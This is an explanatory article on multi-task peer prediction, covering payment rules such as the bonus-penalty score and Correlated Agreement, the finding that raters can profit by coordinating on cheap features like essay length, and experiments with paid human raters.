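# Coordination on cheap shared features in multi-task peer prediction

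## How raters are paid when no one knows the right answer

Peer prediction pays raters for their judgments by comparing their reports with what others report about the same thing. It is meant for tasks where the organizer has no right answer to check against. A rater is anyone paid for a judgment, such as a student who grades classmates, a crowd worker, an annotator who labels data, or a language model. Multi-task peer prediction, which dates from 2013, uses each rater's reports on several similar tasks to separate real agreement from agreement by chance. Economists and computer scientists have proved that, under their assumptions, a rater then earns the most by looking carefully and reporting honestly. However, the payment rewards whatever the raters have in common, which can be something easy to see, such as the length of an essay, instead of the judgment the organizer wanted.

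### Paying for agreement

The right answers are usually unknown because finding them costs too much. Online courses with hundreds of thousands of students cannot hire enough staff to grade every essay, so they have students grade each other's. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, the paper that began the multi-task approach, point out that an organizer who checked every grade would be redoing the whole job. They argue that even random checks would waste too much effort if there were enough of them to make people work, though other researchers dispute this. Testing graders beforehand does not settle the matter either. David Evans of Udacity, an online-course company, worried that students might do their best on a screening assignment and then put in less effort. For some judgments, such as whether a restaurant has a pleasant atmosphere,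 there may be no right answer at all.

When no one knows the right answer, a rater's report can be checked against other raters' reports. Amazon built a rule of this kind into Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid tasks. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, a manual page for a 2014 version of the service, describes a setting that compared each worker's answers with other workers' answers to the same questions. The customer could have the system approve the work of anyone who matched often enough and reject the rest. In a photo-moderation example from Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*, the customer knows the right answer for 5 of 20 photos, and the system measures how much three workers agree on the other 15. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* gave September 30, 2026 as the date Amazon would permanently close the marketplace.

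If graders are paid for agreeing with each other, they can all get paid by always saying "good," without reading the essays. Suppose half the essays in a class are good and half are bad. A grader who reads an essay carefully judges it correctly 80% of the time, and graders make their mistakes independently. Reading an essay takes effort that a grader values at 5 cents. Two careful, honest graders give the same grade when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of essays.

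Suppose the teacher pays $5 for every match. Honest graders average $3.40 an essay, or $3.35 after subtracting the cost of their effort. If they all write "good" without reading, they match every time and earn $5 an essay.

A situation is an equilibrium if nobody in it can gain by changing alone. The honest class and the class that always writes "good" are both in equilibrium. A grader who writes "good" every time among honest classmates matches only half of them and earns less, and so does a lone honest grader among classmates who always write "good." But graders earn more in the lazy equilibrium. If 90% of the essays are good, honesty stops being an equilibrium. A careful grader then writes "good" on 74% of essays, so a classmate who writes "good" without reading matches her 74% of the time, while one who reads matches her only 68% of the time.

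Changing the payment rule does not fix this as long as the raters share only one task. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier proof by Jurca and Faltings for two raters and two possible answers. They showed that any scheme that asks only for the rater's answer and makes honesty an equilibrium also has a higher-paying equilibrium in which the reports carry no information.

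### The bonus-penalty score

Dasgupta and Ghosh's way out was to look at several tasks at once. Two graders who always write "good" agree on the essay they share, but they also "agree" when one compares Alice's grade for one essay with Bob's grade for a different one. Two graders who actually read agree more on the same essay than across essays. The score is the difference:

1. The teacher gives Alice and Bob several essays each, in random order, with at least one in common, and does not tell them which ones they share.
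2. For a shared essay, the bonus is 1 if their grades match and 0 if they do not.
3. The teacher then takes a different essay that Alice graded, and a third that Bob graded. The penalty is 1 if those two grades match and 0 if they do not. (In Dasgupta and Ghosh's general version the penalty uses each grader's average over several other essays.)
4. The score for the shared essay is the bonus minus the penalty. The teacher adds up the scores and multiplies by a dollar rate.

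In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, Alice grades essays 1 and 2, and Bob grades 2, 3 and 4. Both call essay 2 good, which earns the bonus of 1. Alice calls essay 1 bad, while Bob calls 3 bad and 4 good, so her grade matches one of his two and the penalty averages 0.5. Each therefore scores 0.5. On a single essay the score can be as low as −1. To avoid ever charging a grader, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score, which does not change the incentives.

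A grader who gives every essay the same answer earns zero on average, whatever the other grader does. If Alice always writes "good," her chance of matching Bob is the chance that he writes "good." That chance is the same for the essay they share as for any other, so the bonus and the penalty cancel. The same is true if she answers by tossing a coin, even one weighted to match the true share of good essays.

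In the running example the teacher pays $5 times the score. Two honest graders match on 68% of shared essays and on 50% of unrelated ones. The score is 0.18, the pay is $0.90, and each grader nets $0.85 an essay after effort. Here is what Alice can expect if Bob is honest and she tries something else:

| What Alice does | Match, same essay | Match, different essays | Score | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
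| Reads and reports honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | $0.85 |
| Always writes "good" | 50% | 50% | 0 | $0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | $0 |
| Reads, but turns half her "bad" grades into "good" | 59% | 50% | 0.09 | $0.40 |
| Reads and reports the opposite | 32% | 50% | −0.18 | −$0.95 |

### Signals, effort and equilibrium

The table is based on a simple model of how a rater behaves. For each task, the rater first chooses whether to make an effort. Effort has a cost and produces a signal, which is what the rater observes about the task before reporting. Here the signal is either "this essay seems good" or "this essay seems bad," and it is right more than half the time. A rater who makes no effort avoids the cost but can only guess. The rater then decides what to report, which need not match the signal.

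Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for every rater to make the effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. This truthful equilibrium is therefore Pareto dominant. The proof assumes that raters cannot tell tasks apart before working on them, since otherwise they could shirk on the hard ones, and that the dollar rate is high enough to cover the effort. In the example, effort costs 5 cents and honest graders score 0.18, so any rate above about 28 cents is enough. The minimum rate rises when nearly all the essays are alike. With 90% good essays, honest graders score only about 0.065, so a rate of $5 leaves them about 27 cents after effort.

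Two other equilibria remain. In the first, everyone guesses and earns zero, and nobody gains by being the only one to read. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that any number of raters who always report honestly, however small, is enough to end this equilibrium if the pay rate is high enough, because a grader who might be paired with one of them can earn something by reading. In the second, everyone reads and then reports the opposite of what they conclude, which pays exactly as much as honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this equilibrium unnatural and risky, and it is hard to see how a class would arrive at it.

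### More than two grades

Shnayder and colleagues extend the score to any number of possible answers. The plain version, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, still makes honesty the best-paid behavior if, when one rater sees an answer, the other becomes less likely to see any different one. That is plausible for "Does the animal in this photo swim, fly, or walk?" but not for grades on a scale, where a grader who would give a 2 has reason to think the other is more likely to give a 3.

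Suppose two honest graders rate essays "poor," "fair" or "good." They both say "poor" on 20% of essays, "fair" on 15% and "good" on 35%. On another 20%, one says "poor" and the other "fair," and on the remaining 10%, one says "fair" and the other "good." They match on 70% of shared essays and 34% of unrelated ones, and their score is the difference, 0.36. If they agree to write "poor" whenever they think "fair," they match on 90% and 52%, which raises their score to 0.38, so they are paid slightly more for dropping a distinction the teacher asked for.

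Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses. Their condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Their remedy, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two grades as a match whenever that pair occurs together more often than chance would produce. "Poor" and "fair" then match each other, honest graders score 0.38, and merging the two grades gains them nothing. The mechanism guarantees that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty and that every strategy that ignores the essay pays strictly less, a property they call informed truthfulness. Constant answers still earn zero, for the same reason as before. The teacher has to know which grades go together, or estimate it from many reports. With two grades and positively correlated graders, the mechanism is the same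 as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

### What the score measures

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives a common explanation for these results. Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying each rater according to mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one rater's reports helps predict another's. Mutual information is zero if knowing Alice's grade does not change what to expect of Bob's.

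Of the several ways to measure this, the one that matters here uses the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For each pair of grades, it takes the difference between how often the pair occurs and how often it would occur if the graders were unrelated, then adds up these differences, ignoring signs. In the running example, the graders both say "good" on 34% of essays, both say "bad" on 34%, and split on 16% in each direction. Unrelated graders would produce each of the four combinations 25% of the time. Each differs by 0.09, so the total is 0.36.

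The bonus-penalty score, 0.18, is half of that. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the score is always half the mutual information when raters are honest, there are two possible answers, and the raters are right at least half the time. For raters who are not honest, the score is at most half the mutual information of their reports, and it can be much less. For example, a grader who reports the opposite of what she thinks still tells the teacher a great deal about Bob's grades, but her score is −0.18. In the three-grade example, the mutual information is 0.76, and Correlated Agreement pays honest graders half of it, 0.38.

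Honest reports score at least as high as garbled ones because of the data processing inequality, by which garbling a signal cannot raise mutual information. Garbling a signal means changing it before reporting it, by adding noise, rounding up, merging grades or swapping them. Alice knows about Bob's grade only through her own signal, so changing it can weaken her report's connection to his grade but cannot strengthen it. Garbled reports score at most half their mutual information. That is at most half the mutual information of honest reports, which is the score honest reports receive.

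The inequality requires that, given Alice's signal, her report is independent of Bob's signal. This is true if she uses a coin toss to alter her report or is habitually lenient, but not if she also draws on something else that she and Bob can both see.

### One signal per task

The models meet the condition by giving each rater only one signal per task. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a rater who makes no effort is right half the time. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that such a rater receives a useless signal, unrelated to anyone else's. Shnayder and colleagues also treat effort as all-or-nothing, though they concede near the end of their paper that every model in the literature leaves out features the raters were not meant to report.

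*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) still uses "the standard multi-task peer prediction setting", in which each task yields one pair of signals, drawn from a distribution that stays the same from task to task, and a strategy turns a signal into a report. The paper studies how many tasks an organizer needs when nothing is known about that distribution. It proves that with three or fewer tasks, no payment based on mutual information works except one that always averages zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism works with three tasks only because they assume that graders tend to be right, and so tend to agree.

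*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) lets a rater look over all her signals before writing any report, where earlier models had her apply one rule to each task separately, but she still receives one signal per task. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) uses the same independent pairs of signals as Aznag and colleagues. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) applies the method to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Its standard assumptions include that effort is either made or not, that each participant receives one private signal per task, and that signals are related only through the true answer. A grader can also see an essay's length without effort, and none of these proofs covers a report based on that length.

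## Essay graders who report length instead of quality

Students who glance at an essay all learn its length, its formatting and roughly how many grammatical mistakes it contains. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) added such observations to the model of peer grading in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They proved that when graders have this information, no payment based only on their reports can guarantee that honest grading is the best-paid equilibrium.

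### A reading and a glance

In the model, a grader can get two signals about each essay. The high-quality signal is the judgment the teacher wants. It depends on how good the essay is, and getting it takes a fixed amount of effort. Graders get the low-quality signal without effort, but the teacher has no use for it. Similarly, a reviewer could rate a restaurant by its decor without eating there, or a film by its trailer.

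For simplicity, Gao and colleagues (2016) analyzed the extreme case in which the low-effort signal is unrelated to quality and identical for all graders. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown turned the paper into a journal article, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019). In their 2020 extended abstract of that article, the low-effort signal gives graders some information about quality, though less than a careful reading would, and graders agree on it more than on their careful judgments. That version fits essay length better if longer essays tend to be better.

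### What the class earns by reporting length

In the running example, half the essays are good, a careful grader is right 80% of the time, reading costs 5 cents of effort, and the teacher pays $5 times the bonus-penalty score. Suppose also that 70% of the good essays are long and 70% of the bad ones are short, so half of all essays are long. Every grader can tell at a glance whether an essay is long. A grader can therefore skip the reading and write "good" for the long essays and "bad" for the short ones.

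If Alice reads the essays and Bob reports length, their grades match 62% of the time. Alice is right and length matches quality 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), and she is wrong and length is misleading 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). If both report length, their grades always match. On unrelated essays, their grades match half the time whichever strategies they use.

| What Alice does | What her classmates do | Match, same essay | Match, different essays | Score | Alice's pay minus effort |
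|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Read | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | $0.85 |
| Reports length | Read | 62% | 50% | 0.12 | $0.60 |
| Reads | Report length | 62% | 50% | 0.12 | $0.55 |
| Reports length | Report length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | $2.50 |

A class that reports essay length earns almost three times as much as a class that reads the essays, but it gives the teacher less accurate grades. If three honest graders read each essay, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they report length instead, the majority is right 70% of the time, and adding graders does not help because they all make the same mistakes.

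Raising the pay does not make honest grading more profitable than reporting length. If graders are paid $50 times their score, honest graders net $8.95 an essay and length reporters net $25. With two possible grades, no pair of graders can average a score above 0.5, which length reporters already reach. Honest graders would reach it only if they never made a mistake, and they would still bear the cost of reading.

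The low-effort signal need not be related to quality. Graders could write "good" whenever an essay's title has an even number of letters, and if half the titles do, they would earn the same $2.50. Gao and colleagues note that raters can always find a rule like this when they can see a description of what they are rating, since any fixed method of turning text into a number will do. When 90% of the essays are good, honest graders net only about 27 cents, while such a rule still pays $2.50.

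### Swapping the two signals

Gao and colleagues show that no universal payment rule would do better. In 2016, "universal" meant that an organizer can run the rule with any number of raters from three up and without knowing in advance how their signals are related. Most published rules qualify, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, its extension to more grades, and rules that ask each grader to predict classmates' grades as well as give her own. Rules that require the organizer to know the pattern of signals beforehand do not qualify. Neither does the psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, because its guarantee requires infinitely many raters.

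The short proof uses the idea of a signal structure, which is the probability of every combination of the graders' signals. A payment rule can elicit a structure if honest reporting is an equilibrium when the graders have only those signals.

1. Take any universal rule and two structures it can elicit, A and B, where A pays every grader at least as much as B.
2. Imagine a class in which careful reading produces signals with structure B, and a glance produces signals with structure A. The rule is the same for every class, so graders who report the glance earn A's pay and graders who report their reading earn B's pay.
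3. Subtract the cost of reading. The honest graders now have B's pay minus their effort, which is less than A's pay, so every grader prefers the equilibrium in which they all report the glance.

A and B can be the same structure. Glancing at an essay then pays exactly as much as reading it, and graders do better by glancing because it takes less effort. Reporting the glance must also be an equilibrium when graders could read instead. It is one if the two signals are unrelated, because reading an essay then gives a grader no information about what the others will report.

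To make the same argument with two teachers, suppose the first wants to know whether the quotations in each essay are accurate. Checking them takes work, but everyone who checks gets the same answer, while graders' quick impressions agree on only 68% of essays. Under the bonus-penalty score, honest checking is the best-paid equilibrium in this class. The second teacher wants a verdict on each essay's argument. Careful graders agree on 68% of these verdicts, but they all agree about length. The two classes can submit identical sets of grades, and any rule that depends only on the grades must pay them identically. So if a rule pays the first class most for checking quotations, it also pays the second class most for reporting length, which its teacher does not want. Gao and colleagues describe a good outcome as luck, because honesty pays best only if the high-effort signal happens to have a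 structure that pays enough more than every low-effort one to cover the effort. They propose comparing some reports with a teaching assistant's grade to get the missing information.

The 2016 version of the result has two theorems, and the later extended abstract has one. The first 2016 theorem leaves out the cost of effort and shows that in some environment the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto dominant, meaning that some grader would be better off in another equilibrium. The second includes the cost and shows that in some environment the truthful equilibrium is Pareto dominated, meaning that every grader would be better off in another equilibrium. The theorem in the extended abstract also includes the cost, but it shows only the weaker conclusion that the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto dominant.

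Little is lost by leaving out the theorem without effort costs, because it has an exception. A flat fee pays the same in every equilibrium, so honesty still counts as Pareto dominant. Any cost of effort rules out this exception, since graders would have no reason to read the essays for a flat fee.

The definition of a universal rule also became stricter. By 2020 the rule had to guarantee a truthful equilibrium for three or more raters and any number of tasks. Taken literally, this excludes the bonus-penalty score, which needs at least three tasks, but the extended abstract still includes it. Presumably "any number" means any number large enough for the rule to work.

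### Paying less and ceasing to be an equilibrium

Reporting length can undermine honest grading in two different ways, and they call for different remedies.

Honesty is still an equilibrium in the table, but another equilibrium pays much more. A grader whose classmates all read the essays earns 85 cents by reading and 60 cents by reporting length. She also wouldn't gain by reading and then changing her report to match the length. If she thinks a short essay is good, there is still a 63% chance that it is, and an honest classmate is more likely than not to call it good.

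Honesty stops being an equilibrium once reading an essay costs a grader more than 30 cents in effort, the gap between the 90 cents that honest graders earn before effort and the 60 cents that a lone length reporter earns. Suppose the essays are harder and reading one costs 40 cents. A grader with honest classmates now nets 50 cents by reading and 60 cents by reporting length, so she stops reading. Without the length signal, honesty was an equilibrium up to a cost of 90 cents.

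Higher pay solves this second problem. When effort costs 40 cents, honesty is an equilibrium again if graders are paid more than about $6.67 times their score. When it costs 5 cents, the minimum is about 83 cents times the score, three times what it was before graders could use length. But no rate makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

What a class earns by reporting a cheap signal depends only on how well graders agree about it, so title letters pay as well as length, and a signal unrelated to quality can still be the best one for the whole class to report. A single grader whose classmates are honest is more tempted to report a cheap signal the better it matches quality. Title letters would earn her nothing. If length matched quality on 75% of essays instead of 70%, she would earn 75 cents by reporting it, and honesty would stop being an equilibrium once reading cost more than 15 cents.

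### Why the garbling theorem does not apply

This is consistent with the theorem that garbling a signal never increases a grader's reward, because length reporters do not garble the signal they get from reading. They report a different signal, which has more mutual information. The mutual information between two length reporters is 1, compared with 0.36 between two honest graders, because length reporters always agree with each other and write "good" on half the essays and "bad" on the other half.

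The theorem requires that, given Alice's own judgment, her report be independent of what Bob observes. But among the essays Alice would judge good if she read them, she and Bob both report "good" on the long ones and "bad" on the short ones. Their reports are correlated even when her judgment is held fixed, so the condition fails. Shnayder and colleagues' guarantee of informed truthfulness has the same limit, because it covers every way of turning one signal into a report, and length is not part of that signal.

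If we count everything a grader notices as her signal, honest reporting means giving both her verdict and the length, and the theorem holds. But the mutual information between two graders who report both is 1, the same as for length alone. A grader could not gain by garbling her signal, but she would lose nothing by leaving out her verdict, and she would save the 5 cents.

Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call work on low-effort signals an "interesting, but orthogonal" line of research. They study how to learn a good payment rule from the reports themselves, with few tasks and almost any kind of answer, including numbers such as the length of a commute. "Orthogonal" is a fair description when the question is how many tasks are needed, since that has little to do with whether graders have a second signal. It is less fair when applied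 to their conclusions about honesty. Their rules require only stochastic relevance, which means that raters with different signals expect different things of their peers. Essay length easily meets this condition, because a grader who sees a long essay knows that the other graders see one too. A rule that can elicit more kinds of signal will therefore also pay for more kinds of low-effort signal.

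### From the theorem to a class

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that under every universal rule, honesty does not pay best in some environment, but not whether a given class is such an environment. Suppose students check short mathematical proofs, half of which are wrong. Careful checkers agree on 95% of the proofs, while their impressions of neatness agree on 75%. At the running example's rate and cost of effort, checking nets $2.20 and reporting neatness nets $1.25.

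The students could still agree to grade by counting the letters in each essay's title. If there are two grades and honest grading takes any effort, some rule of this kind always does better than honesty under the bonus-penalty score, once effort is counted. A rule about title letters would not occur to students who had not discussed it, but treating long essays as good ones might occur to many of them separately. In practice, the risk depends on which easily checked signals graders would settle on without talking to each other.

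The theorem compares payments in different equilibria but does not predict which one people will reach. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes studied that question in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, using simulations, some based on grades from online courses. They assumed that each strategy spreads through a population in proportion to how much better than average it pays. When raters were paid only for matching, the population could end up with everyone giving the same grade, even if more than half had started out honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, with two grades, the population moved to honesty from every starting point. But raters could only be honest or give the same grade every time.

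The result changes when graders in the running example can also report length. Suppose some share of a grader's classmates do so and the rest read. As that share grows, her average pay from reading falls from 85 cents, while her pay from reporting length rises from 60 cents. The two are equal when about 11% of her classmates report length. Under the same assumption about how strategies spread, a class that starts below that share becomes entirely honest, and a class that starts above it ends up reporting length. Increasing the pay raises this tipping point, but never above 14%.

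Dasgupta and Ghosh say that a few raters who are always honest can end the equilibrium in which everyone guesses. Because of the tipping point, a few would not be enough to end the equilibrium in which everyone reports length in the running example. About 89% of the class would have to be honest regardless of pay. Gao and colleagues leave the effect of such raters to future work. Paid participants reported honestly in some experiments and colluded in another.

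### Can a large class agree on a feature?

One objection is that hundreds of students who never discuss the matter will not all pick the same feature. One might grade by length, another by spelling and a third by whether the essay has references, and their grades would then agree no more often than by chance. In a footnote to the extended abstract, Gao and colleagues concede that a large class might not agree on a single attribute, but argue that students who combined several would arrive at similar estimates.

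They give no calculation, but the running example suggests that they are right. Graders who skim earn more than the 85 cents that honest graders net if they agree on more than 67% of essays. Suppose there are five surface features, each present in half the essays and unrelated to the others, and everyone regards each of them as a good sign. If each student independently picks three at random and writes "good" when an essay has at least two of them, any two students would agree on 74% of essays and earn about $1.19 each. The features of real essays probably go together (a student who gives references may also check the spelling), which would raise the agreement further.

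The payments would also push the students toward more agreement. A student who goes by the majority of all five features agrees with the others on 81% of essays, and if every student does this, they agree on every essay. The objection does hold for features with no obvious meaning, such as title letters, and for features that some students like and others dislike, such as difficult vocabulary.

### Signals finer than the grades

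*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) drops the one-signal assumption in another way. Each grader has one judgment of quality, but on a much finer scale than the grades she can give. Her impression of an essay is a number, which she must report as "good" or "bad." The teacher announces a threshold, and impressions above it count as good.

In their main example, quality follows a bell curve centered on zero, and each impression is the quality plus an error of similar size. Suppose the teacher pays graders only for matching and tells them to write "good" when their impression is above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should then write "good." But her classmate's impression of the same essay will be above 0.1 only about 48% of the time, so she is more likely to match by writing "bad." Once graders just above the bar do this, the bar has in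 effect moved up, and the next grader has the same reason to switch. The bar keeps rising until everyone writes "bad" about every essay.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's score prevents this collapse, but the bar may end up where the teacher doesn't want it. Suppose she sets a high bar of 1, so that honest graders call only 24% of essays good. A grader with an impression of 0.5 should write "bad." But the chance that her classmate has written "good" is 27% on this essay, compared with 24% on unrelated essays, so writing "good" earns her a positive score on average and writing "bad" a negative one. Graders keep lowering the bar until it reaches zero, where half the essays are good and half are bad. That is the only stable outcome in this example, whatever bar the teacher announces.

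Frongillo and colleagues suggest using more grade levels than the teacher needs and merging them afterwards. In their example, with four levels and neighboring grades counted as matches, the graders settle on dividing lines at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The graders still choose the lines, but the teacher can use any of the three as her bar.

This remedy is for graders who all look at quality, and it does not address reports based on length. Frongillo and colleagues mention that raters could base their reports on the first word of an essay and still get the best possible pay. They set the problem aside, writing that such behavior "seems impossible to fully rule out." They add that it can happen without bad intentions, since well-meaning raters also know things like a task's category or difficulty, which affect how they turn an experience into a judgment.

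### Sensors that share a disturbance

A version of the swapping argument has since appeared in work on carbon markets, which pay landowners for carbon stored in their soil. Buyers estimate the carbon using sensors that measure how the soil reflects light, and drying the soil before the measurement makes most of the models estimate too much. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, asked when an organizer who pays according to several such sensors can prevent this manipulation.

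In their model, a sensor's reading is the true amount of carbon, plus the amount of drying multiplied by that sensor's sensitivity to it, plus random error. Suppose all the sensors are equally sensitive, and the landowner dries a site with 20 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil until every reading goes up by 4. The readings now look exactly like those from an undried site with 24 grams, so any rule that depends only on the readings has to treat the two sites alike. If the rule pays honest landowners at least as much for more carbon, drying cannot lower the landowner's payment. The peer scores do not help, because they depend on the differences between readings, which drying has not changed.

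But if the sensors differ in their sensitivity to drying, an organizer who knows the sensitivities can estimate both the drying and the carbon. For example, drying might raise one reading by 4 and another by 1, while real carbon would raise both equally. Song and colleagues prove that drying can be deterred in their model if and only if the sensitivities are not all equal.

Song and colleagues tested the joint estimate with eight machine learning models and 37,280 European soil samples. The most sensitive model reacted to a simulated change in moisture about 250 times as strongly as the least sensitive one. At the highest level of manipulation, ordinary ways of combining readings gave landowners credit for 31% to 57% too much carbon, while the joint estimate was off by only about 1% on average. But the joint method was less precise. On honest sites, a single estimate from it was typically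 off by 57%, against 24% for a weighted average. If the test were set to wrongly accuse 5% of honest landowners, it would catch one who inflated a typical site by 20% only 7.7% of the time. The researchers had no measurements of the same soils wet and dry, so they derived the sensitivities from a model of how water absorbs light.

This solution again relies on information from outside the reports, because the organizer has to know the sensitivities in advance. A universal rule in Gao and colleagues' sense cannot require that. A teacher could try something similar if length influenced some graders more than others and she knew by how much. It would not work on a class that had decided to report length, because all the graders would then respond to length in the same way. Song and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent weakness in their own scheme. If the operators of all the sensors add the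 same amount to their reports, they lose nothing in peer scores, and the landowner's credit rises by the full amount. A group that leaves out even one operator loses pay, because its reports no longer agree with his. Song and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the reports sealed until all are in, and checking identities so that one person cannot pose as several operators.

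## Experiments with people paid for agreeing

The argument about essay length assumes that graders will find the equilibrium that pays them best. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people do this, using nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. When players could earn more by all making the same claim, many groups learned to do so, and hardly any settled on honest reporting. But other researchers have found that paying for agreement makes reports more accurate.

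### The candy game

Players imagine that they are children trick-or-treating on Halloween. They visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. In one type of house, 20% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, and in the other, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks every child which candy it was and pays them according to what they all claim. The candy represents the signal, and the clown represents an organizer who cannot check the reports.

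Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk, but they saw the payment table and a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. The instructions said they could claim either candy. Each player received $1 plus their average payment over the game.

Two of the payment rules compared a player's claim with one other player's. The rest, based on work by Jurca and Faltings, used the claims of all three other players and paid the most for agreeing with two of them. For comparison, some people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round.

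| Payment rule | Players, rounds | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always claim the same candy | Groups that ended on uninformative claims | Groups that ended on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's more | 3, 20 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | At most 5% |
| Matching pays, both candies equally | 3, 20 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
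| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | 4, 20 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Unanimity pays very little | 4, 30 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

When matching on M&M's paid the most, the share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% during the game. When both candies paid equally, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears. Gummy bears are slightly more common (55% of all candies), and players said in the exit survey that they chose gummy bears for this reason. So people who cannot talk can settle on a convention from a small hint, at least in groups of three that see each other's past claims.

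Making the conventions unattractive did not make most players honest. When unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half the players used a strategy close to random, and 20% were honest throughout. When unanimity paid very little, 16% were honest throughout. Two thirds of the people who received a flat fee were honest in every round.

The flat fee had an advantage in this game because players learned which candy they had without effort. The players also had no second signal, so they could coordinate only on a fixed claim, which would score zero on average under the bonus-penalty score, while honest players would score about 0.125. *Trick or Treat* is therefore evidence that people move toward better-paid equilibria, but not that they would do so under a multi-task rule.

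### Experiments in which the payments helped

Gao, Mao and colleagues knew of one earlier experiment meant to evaluate a rule of this kind, an anonymous survey published in 2012. It asked more than 2,000 psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. Some were told that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful they were, as measured by the Bayesian Truth Serum. In this group, 22.5% admitted to ending data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the others. They were also more likely to admit to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted (35% compared with 27%). The groups did not clearly differ on the other eight practices. Nobody knows the true rates, but people have little reason to confess to things they did not do.

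The psychologists got a link to the article the scoring was based on, but not the details. Lehmann's (2024) review of more than 25 payment rules, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls this the "intimidation method". Lehmann finds that telling people that honesty pays improves their answers, but that this would work equally well if the organizer never calculated a score. He describes the evidence that the rules themselves work as "limited and generally weak."

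In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Pu and colleagues told workers how they would be paid. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photo of a crowd. The right answer was 34, but some workers read a false hint that such images contained 60 devices on average. With a flat payment of 5 cents, the hint raised the error in the average answer from 1.1 to 5.6. A bonus for matching another worker reduced the error to 3.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most successful scheme was the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on an unexpected answer. Workers earned a bonus of 6 cents for a match, but only 1 cent if the matching answer was close to 60, and the error fell to 0.8.

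The comparison is less favorable when the flat payment is 1 cent, the same as the base pay in the bonus schemes. Faltings and colleagues found an error of 2.8 with the false hint in this version. They also tried a simplified Bayesian Truth Serum, which did worse than no bonus. Its errors ranged from 7.2 to 11.7, and 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes.

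To set the lower bonus, Faltings and colleagues had to know what the misleading hint was. In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) removed this requirement by estimating how common each answer is from reports on many similar tasks. A match on an answer that makes up half of all reports earns 1 point, a match on one that makes up a tenth earns 9, and a mismatch loses 1. Always giving the same answer earns zero on average, as it does under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score.

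They tried this multi-task rule in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, where students graded each other's answers to three quizzes for bonus points. Three groups took turns with three schemes: the multi-task rule, a reward for simply matching a peer, and a fixed reward. On the third quiz, the 16 students under the multi-task rule got 6.9% of grades wrong, judged against the teaching assistants' corrections. The error rate was 10.5% among the 16 students rewarded for matching and 12.0% among the 14 with a fixed reward.

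Each student gave about 25 to 30 grades on the third quiz, so the improvement amounts to one or two fewer mistakes per student. The researchers found no significant difference on the first two quizzes, and then had students grade more answers. The p-values for the third quiz were 0.026 and 0.0497, and neither would be significant after the usual correction for testing three quizzes. The students had the correct solutions in front of them, so they had little reason to rely on how an answer looked. In the running example of essay grading, the new rule would pay honest graders 0.36 points an essay and graders who report length 1 point, almost the same ratio as before.

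### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in several ways, and no one has varied the differences one at a time. Faltings and colleagues point out that *Trick or Treat* was a repeated game that took no significant effort, unlike ordinary crowd work. Their own workers counted the devices once, without learning what others had answered. Repetition clearly helped the candy players coordinate, but it was not always needed. When M&M's paid the most, about a third of the players claimed M&M's from the first round to the last.

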